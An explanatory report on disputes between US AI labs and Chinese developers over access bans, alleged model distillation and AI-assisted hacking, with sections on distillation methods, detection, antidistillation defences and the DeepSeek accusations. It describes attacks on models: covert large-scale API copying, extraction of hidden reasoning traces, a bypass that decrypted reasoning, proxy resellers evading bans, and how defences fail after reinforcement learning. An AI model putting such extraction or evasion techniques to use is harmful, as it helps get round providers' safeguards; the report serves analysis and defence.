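# US AI labs and China: access bans, copying accusations and hacking reports

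## What have US AI labs done about Chinese users and competitors, and why is it disputed?

Since January 2025, American and Chinese AI developers have openly disputed who may use the leading American models, and for what. American companies have closed their services to Chinese-controlled companies and accused Chinese competitors of copying their models. They have also reported that hackers, some of whom they link to the Chinese state, used their models to break into other organisations' systems. The US government has taken up the copying accusation in its trade and security policy. China's government rejects the accusation, and some AI researchers say the accusers have not shown their evidence.

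### The parties

The American side consists mainly of three frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models: OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Uren (2026) noted in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that all three complained of Chinese copying in February 2026. Anthropic is the most heavily involved. It has publicly accused at least four Chinese developers of copying, and it campaigns for strict limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, so its statements need outside support more than anyone else's.

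DeepSeek is the Chinese developer best known abroad, for the cheap and capable R1 model it released in early 2025. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, MiniMax makes M2, and the e-commerce group Alibaba makes Qwen. Zhipu is also called Z.ai. Several of these companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run. This puts pressure on American prices. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes Kimi as one of several Chinese models that perform well enough for users at little or no cost. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their revenue by selling access to models whose weights they don't release.

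Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has led the accusations, and China's Ministry of Commerce has defended the Chinese companies. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the ministry's spokesperson said the charges had neither evidence nor legal backing. The spokesperson also called them a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research.

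### How copying and misuse come to light

A customer's software sends requests to a lab's model and receives answers through an interface called an API. The labs measure suspected copying in exchanges, each made up of one request and its answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted more than 16 million exchanges from three Chinese developers. Many models also produce step-by-step text before the final answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. A trace gives a copier the steps leading to the answer as well as the answer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, ranked the copying of these traces among the most urgent threats of its kind.

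Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Labs routinely distill their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions. They object to large-scale, covert distillation without the owner's permission, which Anthropic calls illicit, OpenAI calls adversarial and the US security agencies call malicious.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, points out that distillation is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models, so a developer that ignores those terms breaks a contract. In July 2026, American officials raised with Chinese regulators the question of whether such a developer also steals intellectual property, but got no firm commitment.

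China is also an unsupported region for Anthropic, meaning that the company's terms forbid using its services there. People in China get around the ban through proxy resellers, which hide users' identities by selling access through many accounts. US agencies report that these resellers are called "transfer stations". They make copying harder to trace, and Anthropic described one reseller network that mixed copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

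A threat report is a lab's published account of misuse it found on its own service. China is only one subject of these reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that sought help with phishing, a scam network apparently located in Cambodia, and a probably Russian influence operation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers accounts that invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to spread criticism of the United States.

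Such reports depend on attribution, the judgement that a particular person, company or state was behind an activity. Each step in attribution needs more evidence than the one before. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing can show that a group of accounts acted together. To tie the group to a company, a lab needs something like request metadata that match an employee's public profile. Linking it to a government is harder still. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI judged that six Chinese developers had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them to.

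### Refusing service, accusing a competitor, reporting hackers

People often discuss these three acts as one campaign, although they call for different kinds of proof.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) denies service to any organisation that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever that organisation operates. Anthropic did not have to show that any particular customer had misbehaved, so outsiders can question whether the rule works and what its downsides are, but they have no factual accusation to refute.

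Most of the evidence for an accusation of copying is in the accuser's own logs, so the accused can deny it and outsiders can rarely check. In September 2026, OpenAI linked part of a copying campaign to people working for Moonshot but published no technical grounds for the link. It told Johnson's publication that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

Reports of hacking also start from a lab's logs, but they are easier to test, at least in principle, because intrusions leave traces with victims and security companies. For example, Anthropic said in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its identification of a Russian espionage operator was consistent with earlier public reporting, and that Microsoft had described the same method of theft two months before.

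The labs have helped to blur the line between security threats and commercial competition. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists distillation as one of seven "harm areas", beside surveillance, biological misuse and weapons development. The US agencies made their accusations in a cybersecurity advisory, a format they ordinarily use to warn of intruders, although a company that sends questions to a model and trains on the answers has not broken into a computer. Anthropic gave both security and commercial reasons for its ownership rule from the start. It cited the danger that Chinese companies would have to serve military and intelligence agencies, and the prospect that they would use Claude to "compete globally" with American and allied firms.

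### Copied outputs, stolen weights, misused models

A lab's potential loss also varies. Someone who copies a model through its API gets text, while the lab keeps the model and may have been paid for the queries. The copier still needs chips and engineers to train a model on that text. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the result depends partly on the number of outputs collected and partly on the computing power available. Reuters reported that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities.

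Theft of a model's weights would be far worse for the lab than distillation. A thief would have the model itself, and could run it without any training and strip out its safeguards. Labs call protection against such theft "weight security". American officials often call distillation "theft", but the main public charges against Chinese developers are about querying models, not stealing weights. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the operators had not broken its encryption, compromised a database or reached stored conversations. In written testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood also distinguished "the perennial methods of economic theft and espionage" from methods unique to AI.

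When hackers misuse a model against third parties, the lab loses no secrets, and the victims are usually not its customers. The important factor in these cases is uplift, or how much more the attacker achieved with AI than without it. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by an operation's speed, scale and depth.

Copying a model through the API and stealing its weights require different defenses. Identity checks and ownership rules may slow copying, but they do nothing to stop an intruder who has reached the server where the weights are stored. A lab can therefore be strict with Chinese customers and still protect its weights poorly.

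### Timeline

- January 2025: David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*.
- September 4, 2025: Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies worldwide.
- October 2025: OpenAI reported banning Chinese-language accounts that had sought help with phishing.
- November 2025: Anthropic reported a largely automated hacking campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group.
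- February 2026: OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, Defense One (2026) reported.
- February 23, 2026: Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of illicit distillation.
- April 15, 2026: A bill against "AI model theft" entered the House, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.
- April 22, 2026: The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.
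- April 23, 2026: Kratsios accused mainly China-based actors of industrial-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).
- Spring 2026: The State Department told its diplomats to raise distillation with other governments, TechRadar reported.
- Late June 2026: Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign then known, Uren reported.
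- July 2026: US and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu, according to AsiaOne.
- July 16, 2026: Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model.
- July 22, 2026: Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).
- September 8, 2026: The NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers.
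- September 9, 2026: China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.
- September 2026: Anthropic published a threat report on misuse since December 2025.
- September 30, 2026: OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract its models' reasoning, part of which it tied to Moonshot.
- November 16, 2026: Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips.
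- November 17, 2026: Reuters published its review of more than 300 Chinese documents on distillation.

### Two readings of the same events

On one reading, rivalry with China pushed the labs into security work and disclosure that benefit everyone. After the July 2026 campaign, OpenAI fixed the bug that had let users move encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and decrypt it there. It also tightened sign-up and passed information to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic says it has built tools to spot coordinated accounts, checks educational and start-up accounts more strictly, and shares technical indicators with competing labs.

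The other reading is that the labs found a patriotic case against cheaper competitors. Anthropic's statements lend this some support. In February 2026 it argued that distillation strengthens the case for chip export controls, which it already favoured, and that observers who credit Chinese progress to innovation are mistaken. Fortune (2026) reported the complaint alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* makes a similar point about the lawsuits that American labs face over their training data. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports on researchers who saw no evidence for the charge against that model. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026)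 reports that borrowing runs in both directions, since prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

An accusation may be accurate and also help the accuser's business, so motive alone is weak evidence of whether it is true. Four other kinds of evidence are more useful.

One consideration is whether a lab's position costs it money, because a lab that gives up revenue is harder to suspect of opportunism. Anthropic's ownership rule does give up sales. But Claude was already unavailable in China, so the only new losses are sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, some of which were potential competitors.

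Outside confirmation should come from someone with separate data and no stake in the result, and it may support only part of a claim. In August 2026, independent researchers told OpenAI about a flaw similar to the one the copiers had used. This makes OpenAI's account of the method more credible, but it doesn't help identify the copiers. Agreement from US agencies carries some weight, but less than it might seem, because the US government is a party to the rivalry. Anthropic also shares its indicators with the authorities, so the agencies may be partly repeating what the labs told them. An admission by an accused company, or a Chinese research paper that describes the practice, would be stronger evidence.

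The labs might have used account checks anyway, because they also help against Russian spies, extortion gangs and ordinary fraudsters. A defence that makes sense only against copying would be better evidence for the first reading. The agencies recommend one such defence, which is to subtly alter the answers that suspected copiers receive so that those answers are less useful for training. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards with a similar purpose.

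Finally, a lab's findings are more credible when they hurt the lab. Anthropic's report that Chinese developers covet Claude's "most differentiated capabilities" is close to an advertisement. But in the same post, Anthropic admits that a single reseller network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, which reflects poorly on its own controls. Restraint also adds credibility. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July 2026 that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*, although the White House was already accusing Moonshot and it would have been easy to say yes. A lab's refusal to publish its technical evidence counts against it only weakly, because explaining how it caught one copier would help the next one avoid detection.

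## How can one lab train its model on another lab's answers?

Distillation began as a way for developers to shrink their own models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained small neural networks to imitate large ones that were too expensive to run for many users. Researchers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student. The method works the same way when the teacher belongs to a competitor, but the competitor's API usually gives the copier less information than a developer gets from its own model.

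### From prompts to a trained model

A copier first needs prompts, which it can write itself, take from public collections of maths and coding problems, or draw from its own customers' questions. Hard problems are the most useful, because the student gains little from answers it could already have produced. The copier sends the prompts to the teacher, stores the answers and filters them. Software can reject wrong solutions to maths problems with known answers, and code that fails its tests. The copier will also want to drop refusals, duplicates and answers that break off halfway. It then fine-tunes the student on the remaining answers, which means training it further so that it becomes more likely to answer as the teacher does.

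A capable developer would probably follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem many times and training makes the correct attempts more probable. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on maths questions by distillation, by reinforcement learning, and by distillation followed by reinforcement learning, which gave the highest accuracy. Distillation mainly increased the range of problems a model could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made those successes more reliable. This suggests that copied answers give a developer's own training a better starting point but don't replace it.

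### The mathematics

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training lowers a "loss", a number that measures how far the model is from its target. In classic distillation, the target is the teacher's full set of probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{k \in V} P(k \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log S(k \mid x, y_{<t})$$

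where $P$ is the teacher's probability, $S$ is the student's, $V$ is the vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every position. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied this loss to machine translation. Hinton's group had also added a "temperature" $T$. They computed each probability from the network's raw scores $z$ as

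$$P_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Raising $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, so that unlikely options have more influence on the student.

A copier who receives only text can't calculate any of this. It knows which token the teacher chose at each position, but not how probable the alternatives were. It therefore treats the chosen token as certain, and the loss shrinks to

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = -\log S(y \mid x)$$

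Minimising this loss maximises the log-probability that the student gives to the teacher's answer. Developers use the same formula to train on text written by people.

The student can learn from the missing probabilities, even the very small ones, which things resemble each other. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, an image classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely still to mistake it for a carrot. In their test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when also trained to match a large network's probabilities. The large network made 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected the student's general bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6 percent of the threes in the test.

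A copier that sees only text can make up for much of the missing information by collecting more answers. Kim and Rush point out that the training loss on text alone, averaged over answers sampled from the teacher, equals the loss for the teacher's full distribution over whole answers. More samples therefore bring the copier closer to training on that full distribution, but they require more queries. In practice, a few samples may be enough. For one language pair, the teacher's top-ranked translation held on average only 1.3 percent of its total probability. Yet students trained on top-ranked translations alone did better from English to German than students trained to match the probabilities word by word.

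### Grader, task-writer, cleaner

The labs also describe uses in which the student may never see the teacher's answer to the problem it is working on.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. A computer can check a sum or run a program, but it can't check a legal memo or a piece of advice that way. For those, developers use a reward model, a model that grades answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, using it as a reward model. The student then trains on its own attempts and gets only a score from Claude. The Frontier Model Forum adds that copiers may ask a grader to explain its method in full, because its criteria and the errors it finds are also useful training material. The Forum also describes training a separate model to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, then training the student until that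 model can no longer tell them apart.

Reinforcement learning also needs many problems, each with a way to check the solution. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says Zhipu used Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests. According to Anthropic, Zhipu also used Claude to score and filter training data and to clean up reasoning text Zhipu had already collected.

These uses go beyond the usual meaning of "distillation". Javaheri and colleagues class grading as a way to improve a rival model without distillation. A model trained with Claude's scores is less likely to write like Claude than one trained on Claude's prose, so its writing is less likely to show that Claude was used.

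### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

The final answer to a maths problem may be a single number, and a student trained on that number alone has to find the method by itself. A trace shows how the teacher divided up the problem, checked its steps and recovered from mistakes. It also adds many more terms to the sum in the text-only loss, so each problem provides more training. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-R1's output on a set of reasoning problems averaged about 5,090 words with the trace and 284 without it.

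Their training runs also suggest that traces help. A student with 3 billion parameters scored 47.6 percent on a standard maths test after training on about 1,000 answers with traces from Qwen3-8B. The same student scored 43.2 percent when its training answers to the same problems came from Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger teacher that produces no traces. The two teachers differ in other ways, so traces may explain only part of the gap.

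Anthropic argues that general reasoning carries over between subjects. It says its unpublished experiments showed that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore show API customers a summary of the reasoning and hide the full trace. Copiers have tried to extract the hidden text, and Anthropic says that some succeeded. But they may not need it. Javaheri's team reconstructed approximate traces from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and a Gemini Flash model. For the Claude and GPT models, the team could compare the reconstructions with the full traces. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the reconstructions did about as well as students trained on the full traces. The experiments covered only maths and students of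 up to 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that Chinese developers train.

### What 16 million exchanges amount to

Anthropic did not say how many tokens were in the 16 million exchanges it reported in February 2026. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion. That would be about 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek reported using to pre-train its V3 model. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of general text.

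But a copier would use such text mainly in later stages, which need far less of it. DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 samples to distil its R1 model into smaller ones, and 16 million is 20 times as many. Rawat and colleagues used only about 1,000 answers from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to raise a small student model's maths score from 39.8 to 53.4 percent, though the same method failed to improve 5 of the 24 students they trained.

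Of the 16 million exchanges, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, which is less than a fifth of the number of samples in DeepSeek's own distillation work. Not every exchange becomes a training sample, because copiers discard some answers and use other exchanges only to grade or clean existing data. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days to Zhipu and said that most of them were for cleaning. The 2,000-token average is also a guess, since it would be too low for long traces and too high for a grader that returns only a score.

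### How a provider spots copying

Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had received, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst, give insights based on real data, and explain the reasoning behind them. Any consultancy might send such a request, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

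Providers therefore look for patterns across requests and accounts. Repeated prompt structures suggest that a program is filling in a template, and shared payment methods or synchronised timing link accounts to each other. A high volume of requests concentrated on coding or reasoning looks more like an attempt to build a training set than ordinary use, which is more varied. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI also advise providers to flag new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription. Anthropic has trained classifiers, models that sort traffic automatically, to recognise extraction attempts.

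Honest customers produce many of the same patterns. A company processing a million insurance claims sends a million nearly identical prompts. A researcher running a benchmark does the same, and a safety tester may ask for detailed reasoning on purpose. eSecurity Planet notes that high volume alone does not show malicious activity. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every method on its list also has benign uses.

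Copiers are rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose that 1,000 of a provider's 1 million accounts belong to copiers, and that a detector catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 950 copiers and 9,990 honest customers, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but the effect appears whenever copiers are rare. Providers can reduce such errors by linking accounts to each other before acting, but this takes time, and proxy resellers make it harder. Javaheri and colleagues infer from the published reports that providers mostly recognise campaigns in hindsight rather than stopping them as they happen.

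### Testing a suspect model

Provider logs can show that someone collected answers, but not that anyone trained on them. Several research groups have looked for evidence in the student model instead. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues tried to identify teacher models from their students' summaries and answers to questions. Shared phrases were an unreliable guide, but students did pick up the sequences of parts of speech that their teachers tended to use.

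Rawat and colleagues got much stronger results by comparing a suspect with an earlier version of itself. They take text $y$ that a possible teacher wrote in reply to a prompt $x$ and calculate

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\log S(y \mid x) - \log R(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $S$ is the suspect model, $R$ is its earlier version and $n$ is the number of tokens. A high score means that the teacher's text has become more predictable to the model since the earlier version. The comparison is essential because some models write text that any other model finds easy to predict. Without it, the raw log-probability never picked out the right teacher when that teacher was Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B.

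With the comparison, the method correctly picked the teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that the researchers had trained and kept. In one test, the right teacher stood out after only 32 training examples. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of seven publicly released models, choosing from ten candidate teachers without access to the training prompts. These models can serve as a test because their teacher is publicly known.

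Identifying the teacher is easier than deciding whether there was one. To answer the yes-or-no question, the researchers set a threshold for how far the top candidate must lead the next. They were right in 82.9 percent of cases for students not used to set the threshold, but in only 60.5 percent for unfamiliar teachers, where guessing would score 50 percent. In that harder test, they removed the true teacher from the list for each of the 19 students, and the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher five times.

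A larger obstacle to using the method in the dispute with China is that American labs hide their models' traces, so outsiders lack the text that the test needs most. When the researchers hid DeepSeek-R1's traces and compared only its final answers, identification fell to zero. A lab could run the test with its own hidden traces, but the evidence would again come from the accuser. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research. The method also assumes a single teacher in the last stage of training, but a real developer may mix several teachers' answers or have one model rewrite another's.

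### Making answers less useful for training

A provider can also try to spoil the copy. Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed changing how the teacher picks its tokens, so that its reasoning still serves a reader but trains a student badly. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the rule in a form equivalent to

$$\tilde{P}(k) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log P(k)}{T} + \lambda\,\Delta(k)\right)$$

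Here $\Delta(k)$ estimates how much token $k$ would harm a model trained on it, based on a small stand-in student. If the provider sets $\lambda$ to zero, the teacher writes normally, and higher values spoil the text more.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) found that the student's accuracy falls faster than the teacher's as $\lambda$ rises. The paper also found that the altered text often contains visible noise and that the method needs two extra passes through the stand-in model for every step of the answer.

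Javaheri and colleagues then tested what happens when the copier keeps training the student. They used three strengths of the defence, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 percent. All three harmed the student at first. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions had almost caught up with a student trained on clean text, and they beat one trained by reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest version did lasting damage, and it made the teacher too inaccurate to sell. Even a 10 percent loss is probably more than a commercial provider would accept.

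This result also bears on the American agencies' advice to alter the answers given to suspected copiers. SecureWorld lists the suggested changes as shallower reasoning, different but correct routes to an answer, and changes of style. If the answers stay correct and informative, a copier who then uses reinforcement learning may lose little. The agencies want providers to make the changes without telling the account holder, so a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

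Watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in a model's text, could help a provider prove copying afterwards, but Rawat and colleagues cite research showing that further training can weaken or remove them. Javaheri's team sees more promise in defences that judge batches of related requests, because a batch can reveal a purpose that no single request does. Such a defence would have to connect requests from many accounts and locations while the copying was still under way.

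## Did DeepSeek train on American models?

The first widely publicised accusation concerned R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general model it had released a month earlier. Few reasoning models existed then, and the best known was OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024 and in full that December. Rumours that DeepSeek had distilled other companies' models began with V3 and grew after R1, according to *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025).

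### The accusation of January 2025

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had evidence linking DeepSeek to distillation, but it gave no proof, according to DatacenterDynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative*. OpenAI also declined to give Nolan details when asked. Its public statement said that companies based in China "and others" were constantly trying to distil American models, but didn't name DeepSeek. OpenAI added that it had worked with Microsoft to find such attempts and close the accounts behind them.

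*Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported a more specific claim from anonymous sources, who said Microsoft's security researchers had seen people take a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek. The timing fits, since DeepSeek released V3 and R1 soon afterwards. But this was a suspicion that Microsoft and OpenAI were still investigating.

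David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, then told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. He did not describe the evidence, and Nolan took him to mean OpenAI's. His remark therefore shows that a senior official believed OpenAI, but it does not independently confirm the claim.

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, so ordinary queries would have given DeepSeek only the answers. Nolan suggests the answers alone might have helped, because o1 set them out step by step.

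In April 2025, the House select committee on China concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1 from OpenAI's models. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) quotes this finding and says that independent reporting has corroborated it, but the two articles it cites offer little corroboration. Nolan's article repeats Sacks's remark and notes that OpenAI refused to give details. The headline of the other, from the Wall Street Journal, says only that OpenAI was investigating.

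Later accounts treated the claim as more certain. In February 2026, the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, said that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says that OpenAI and Microsoft both claimed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT. But the reports from that month describe Microsoft as investigating, and it did not immediately respond to Nolan's questions.

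### What DeepSeek has disclosed

DeepSeek addressed part of the accusation in the supplement to its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in peer-reviewed form in September 2025. DeepSeek wrote that it had trained V3-Base, the pre-trained version of V3 from which it developed R1, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data (text generated by a model). The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from CRFM, a Stanford centre that grades developers on disclosure, quotes the supplement.

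DeepSeek also admitted that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so V3-Base might have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. It denied deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs during the "cooldown", the last part of pre-training.

Mahmood points out that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, and takes this as a sign of large-scale distillation. But a model trained on many web pages containing ChatGPT's answers might do the same, so the behaviour does little to show which happened.

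The denial covers only pre-training, whereas a copier would mainly use another lab's answers in the later stages. The R1 paper describes those stages. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base to produce R1-Zero, whose output was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek therefore fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand long worked examples, which it called cold-start data, before starting reinforcement learning. It got these examples partly by rewriting R1-Zero's outputs, with human annotators doing the final editing, and partly by "directly prompting models" for detailed answers that included self-checks. It also reused some of V3's fine-tuning data for tasks other than reasoning.

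In the passage that Stanford CRFM quotes, DeepSeek does not name the models it prompted, which may have been its own. Stanford CRFM says the *Nature* paper explains how V3 and other models helped generate data, but finds that DeepSeek has not fully disclosed where it got the data for turning V3 into R1. Mahmood, citing the R1 paper, writes that DeepSeek's researchers probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples. That matches the size of the cold-start set, but his claim is still an inference, because the quoted passage does not mention OpenAI.

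If DeepSeek's account is accurate, R1-Zero learned to reason without those examples, so they were not the source of R1's basic reasoning ability. DeepSeek says that adding them made R1 more readable and improved its performance.

DeepSeek says in a separate disclosure that it also licenses datasets from outside providers, which it does not name. According to Anthropic, some resellers record their users' conversations with American models and sell the transcripts to Chinese developers. A developer that bought these transcripts could train on an American model's answers without opening an account with the American lab. Anthropic named SenseTime, but not DeepSeek, as a buyer.

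OpenAI could test its claim about R1 directly by using o1's hidden traces to apply Rawat and colleagues' method to V3-Base and R1, since both are open-weight models. It would have to run the same comparison with other possible teachers, because learning to reason probably makes any reasoning text more predictable to a model. A clear match with o1 would be better evidence than account logs, because it would bear on what DeepSeek trained on and not only on what someone downloaded.

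### The $5.6 million training run

Much of the excitement about R1 came from a cost figure that DeepSeek had published for V3. heise online's *DeepSeek* explains the calculation. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of just under 2.8 million chip-hours, which is about eight weeks of continuous running. It assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

$$2.8 \text{ million hours} \times \$2 \approx \$5.6 \text{ million}$$

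In the same paper, DeepSeek wrote that the sum covered only V3's official training run and left out earlier research and experiments "on architectures, algorithms or data". The figure also leaves out the cost of buying chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 60,000 Nvidia accelerators through its parent company, High-Flyer. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* notes that the figure omits chips and other infrastructure, but says DeepSeek has disclosed too little for anyone to accuse it of understating its costs.

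V3's $5.6 million is more fairly compared with what other labs spend on training a model, although many people read it as the full price of building one. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* notes that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but had to raise billions because it also paid for staff, experiments and data. V3 was still cheap compared with Sonnet's training, but the difference is far less astonishing than a comparison with those billions suggests.

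In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI called the figure misleading because it excludes "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". SecureWorld points out that the agencies offered no independent accounting of DeepSeek's costs. Their objection also assumes that DeepSeek used a lot of distilled data for V3, which is the point in dispute.

The agencies do not explain what they mean by "true cost". The fees for the queries would have been small. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of copied answers would cost $100,000, or less than 2 percent of the published $5.6 million. Copying could have saved DeepSeek much more on research, but the published figure never included research. Copied answers would not have made the training run itself much cheaper either, because pre-training took up most of the chip-hours. The $5.6 million figure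 is a poor guide to the cost of developing such a model, whether or not DeepSeek copied anything.

### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

OpenAI made a more detailed accusation on February 12, 2026, in a memo to the House select committee. Bloomberg News reviewed the memo, and Taipei Times (2026) carried its story. OpenAI wrote that an internal review indicated that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers, services that forward requests and in this case hid where they came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically, and it mentioned networks of unauthorised resellers.

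The memo is more specific than anything OpenAI had said publicly in January 2025. It links accounts to DeepSeek's staff, and Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw it for Reuters, quote OpenAI as saying it had "observed" those accounts developing ways around its restrictions. But the disguised routing is weak evidence of distillation, because anyone in China who wants to use OpenAI's models has to get around the company's regional block, even an engineer who just wants help with code. Automated collection is more suspicious, although developers also query competitors' models automatically to compare them with their own. The number and contents of the requests would help distinguish these possibilities, but the published reports on the memo don't give them.

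In its memo, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, and Bloomberg reported that the purpose was to train the successor to R1. The memo is therefore better evidence about the models DeepSeek was developing in 2026 than about R1.

### Anthropic's two counts

Eleven days after the memo, Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek. The accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic said it had used request metadata, the technical information sent with each request, to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It also said that other companies had "in some cases" seen the same actors on their own platforms, but it did not say whether those actors included DeepSeek.

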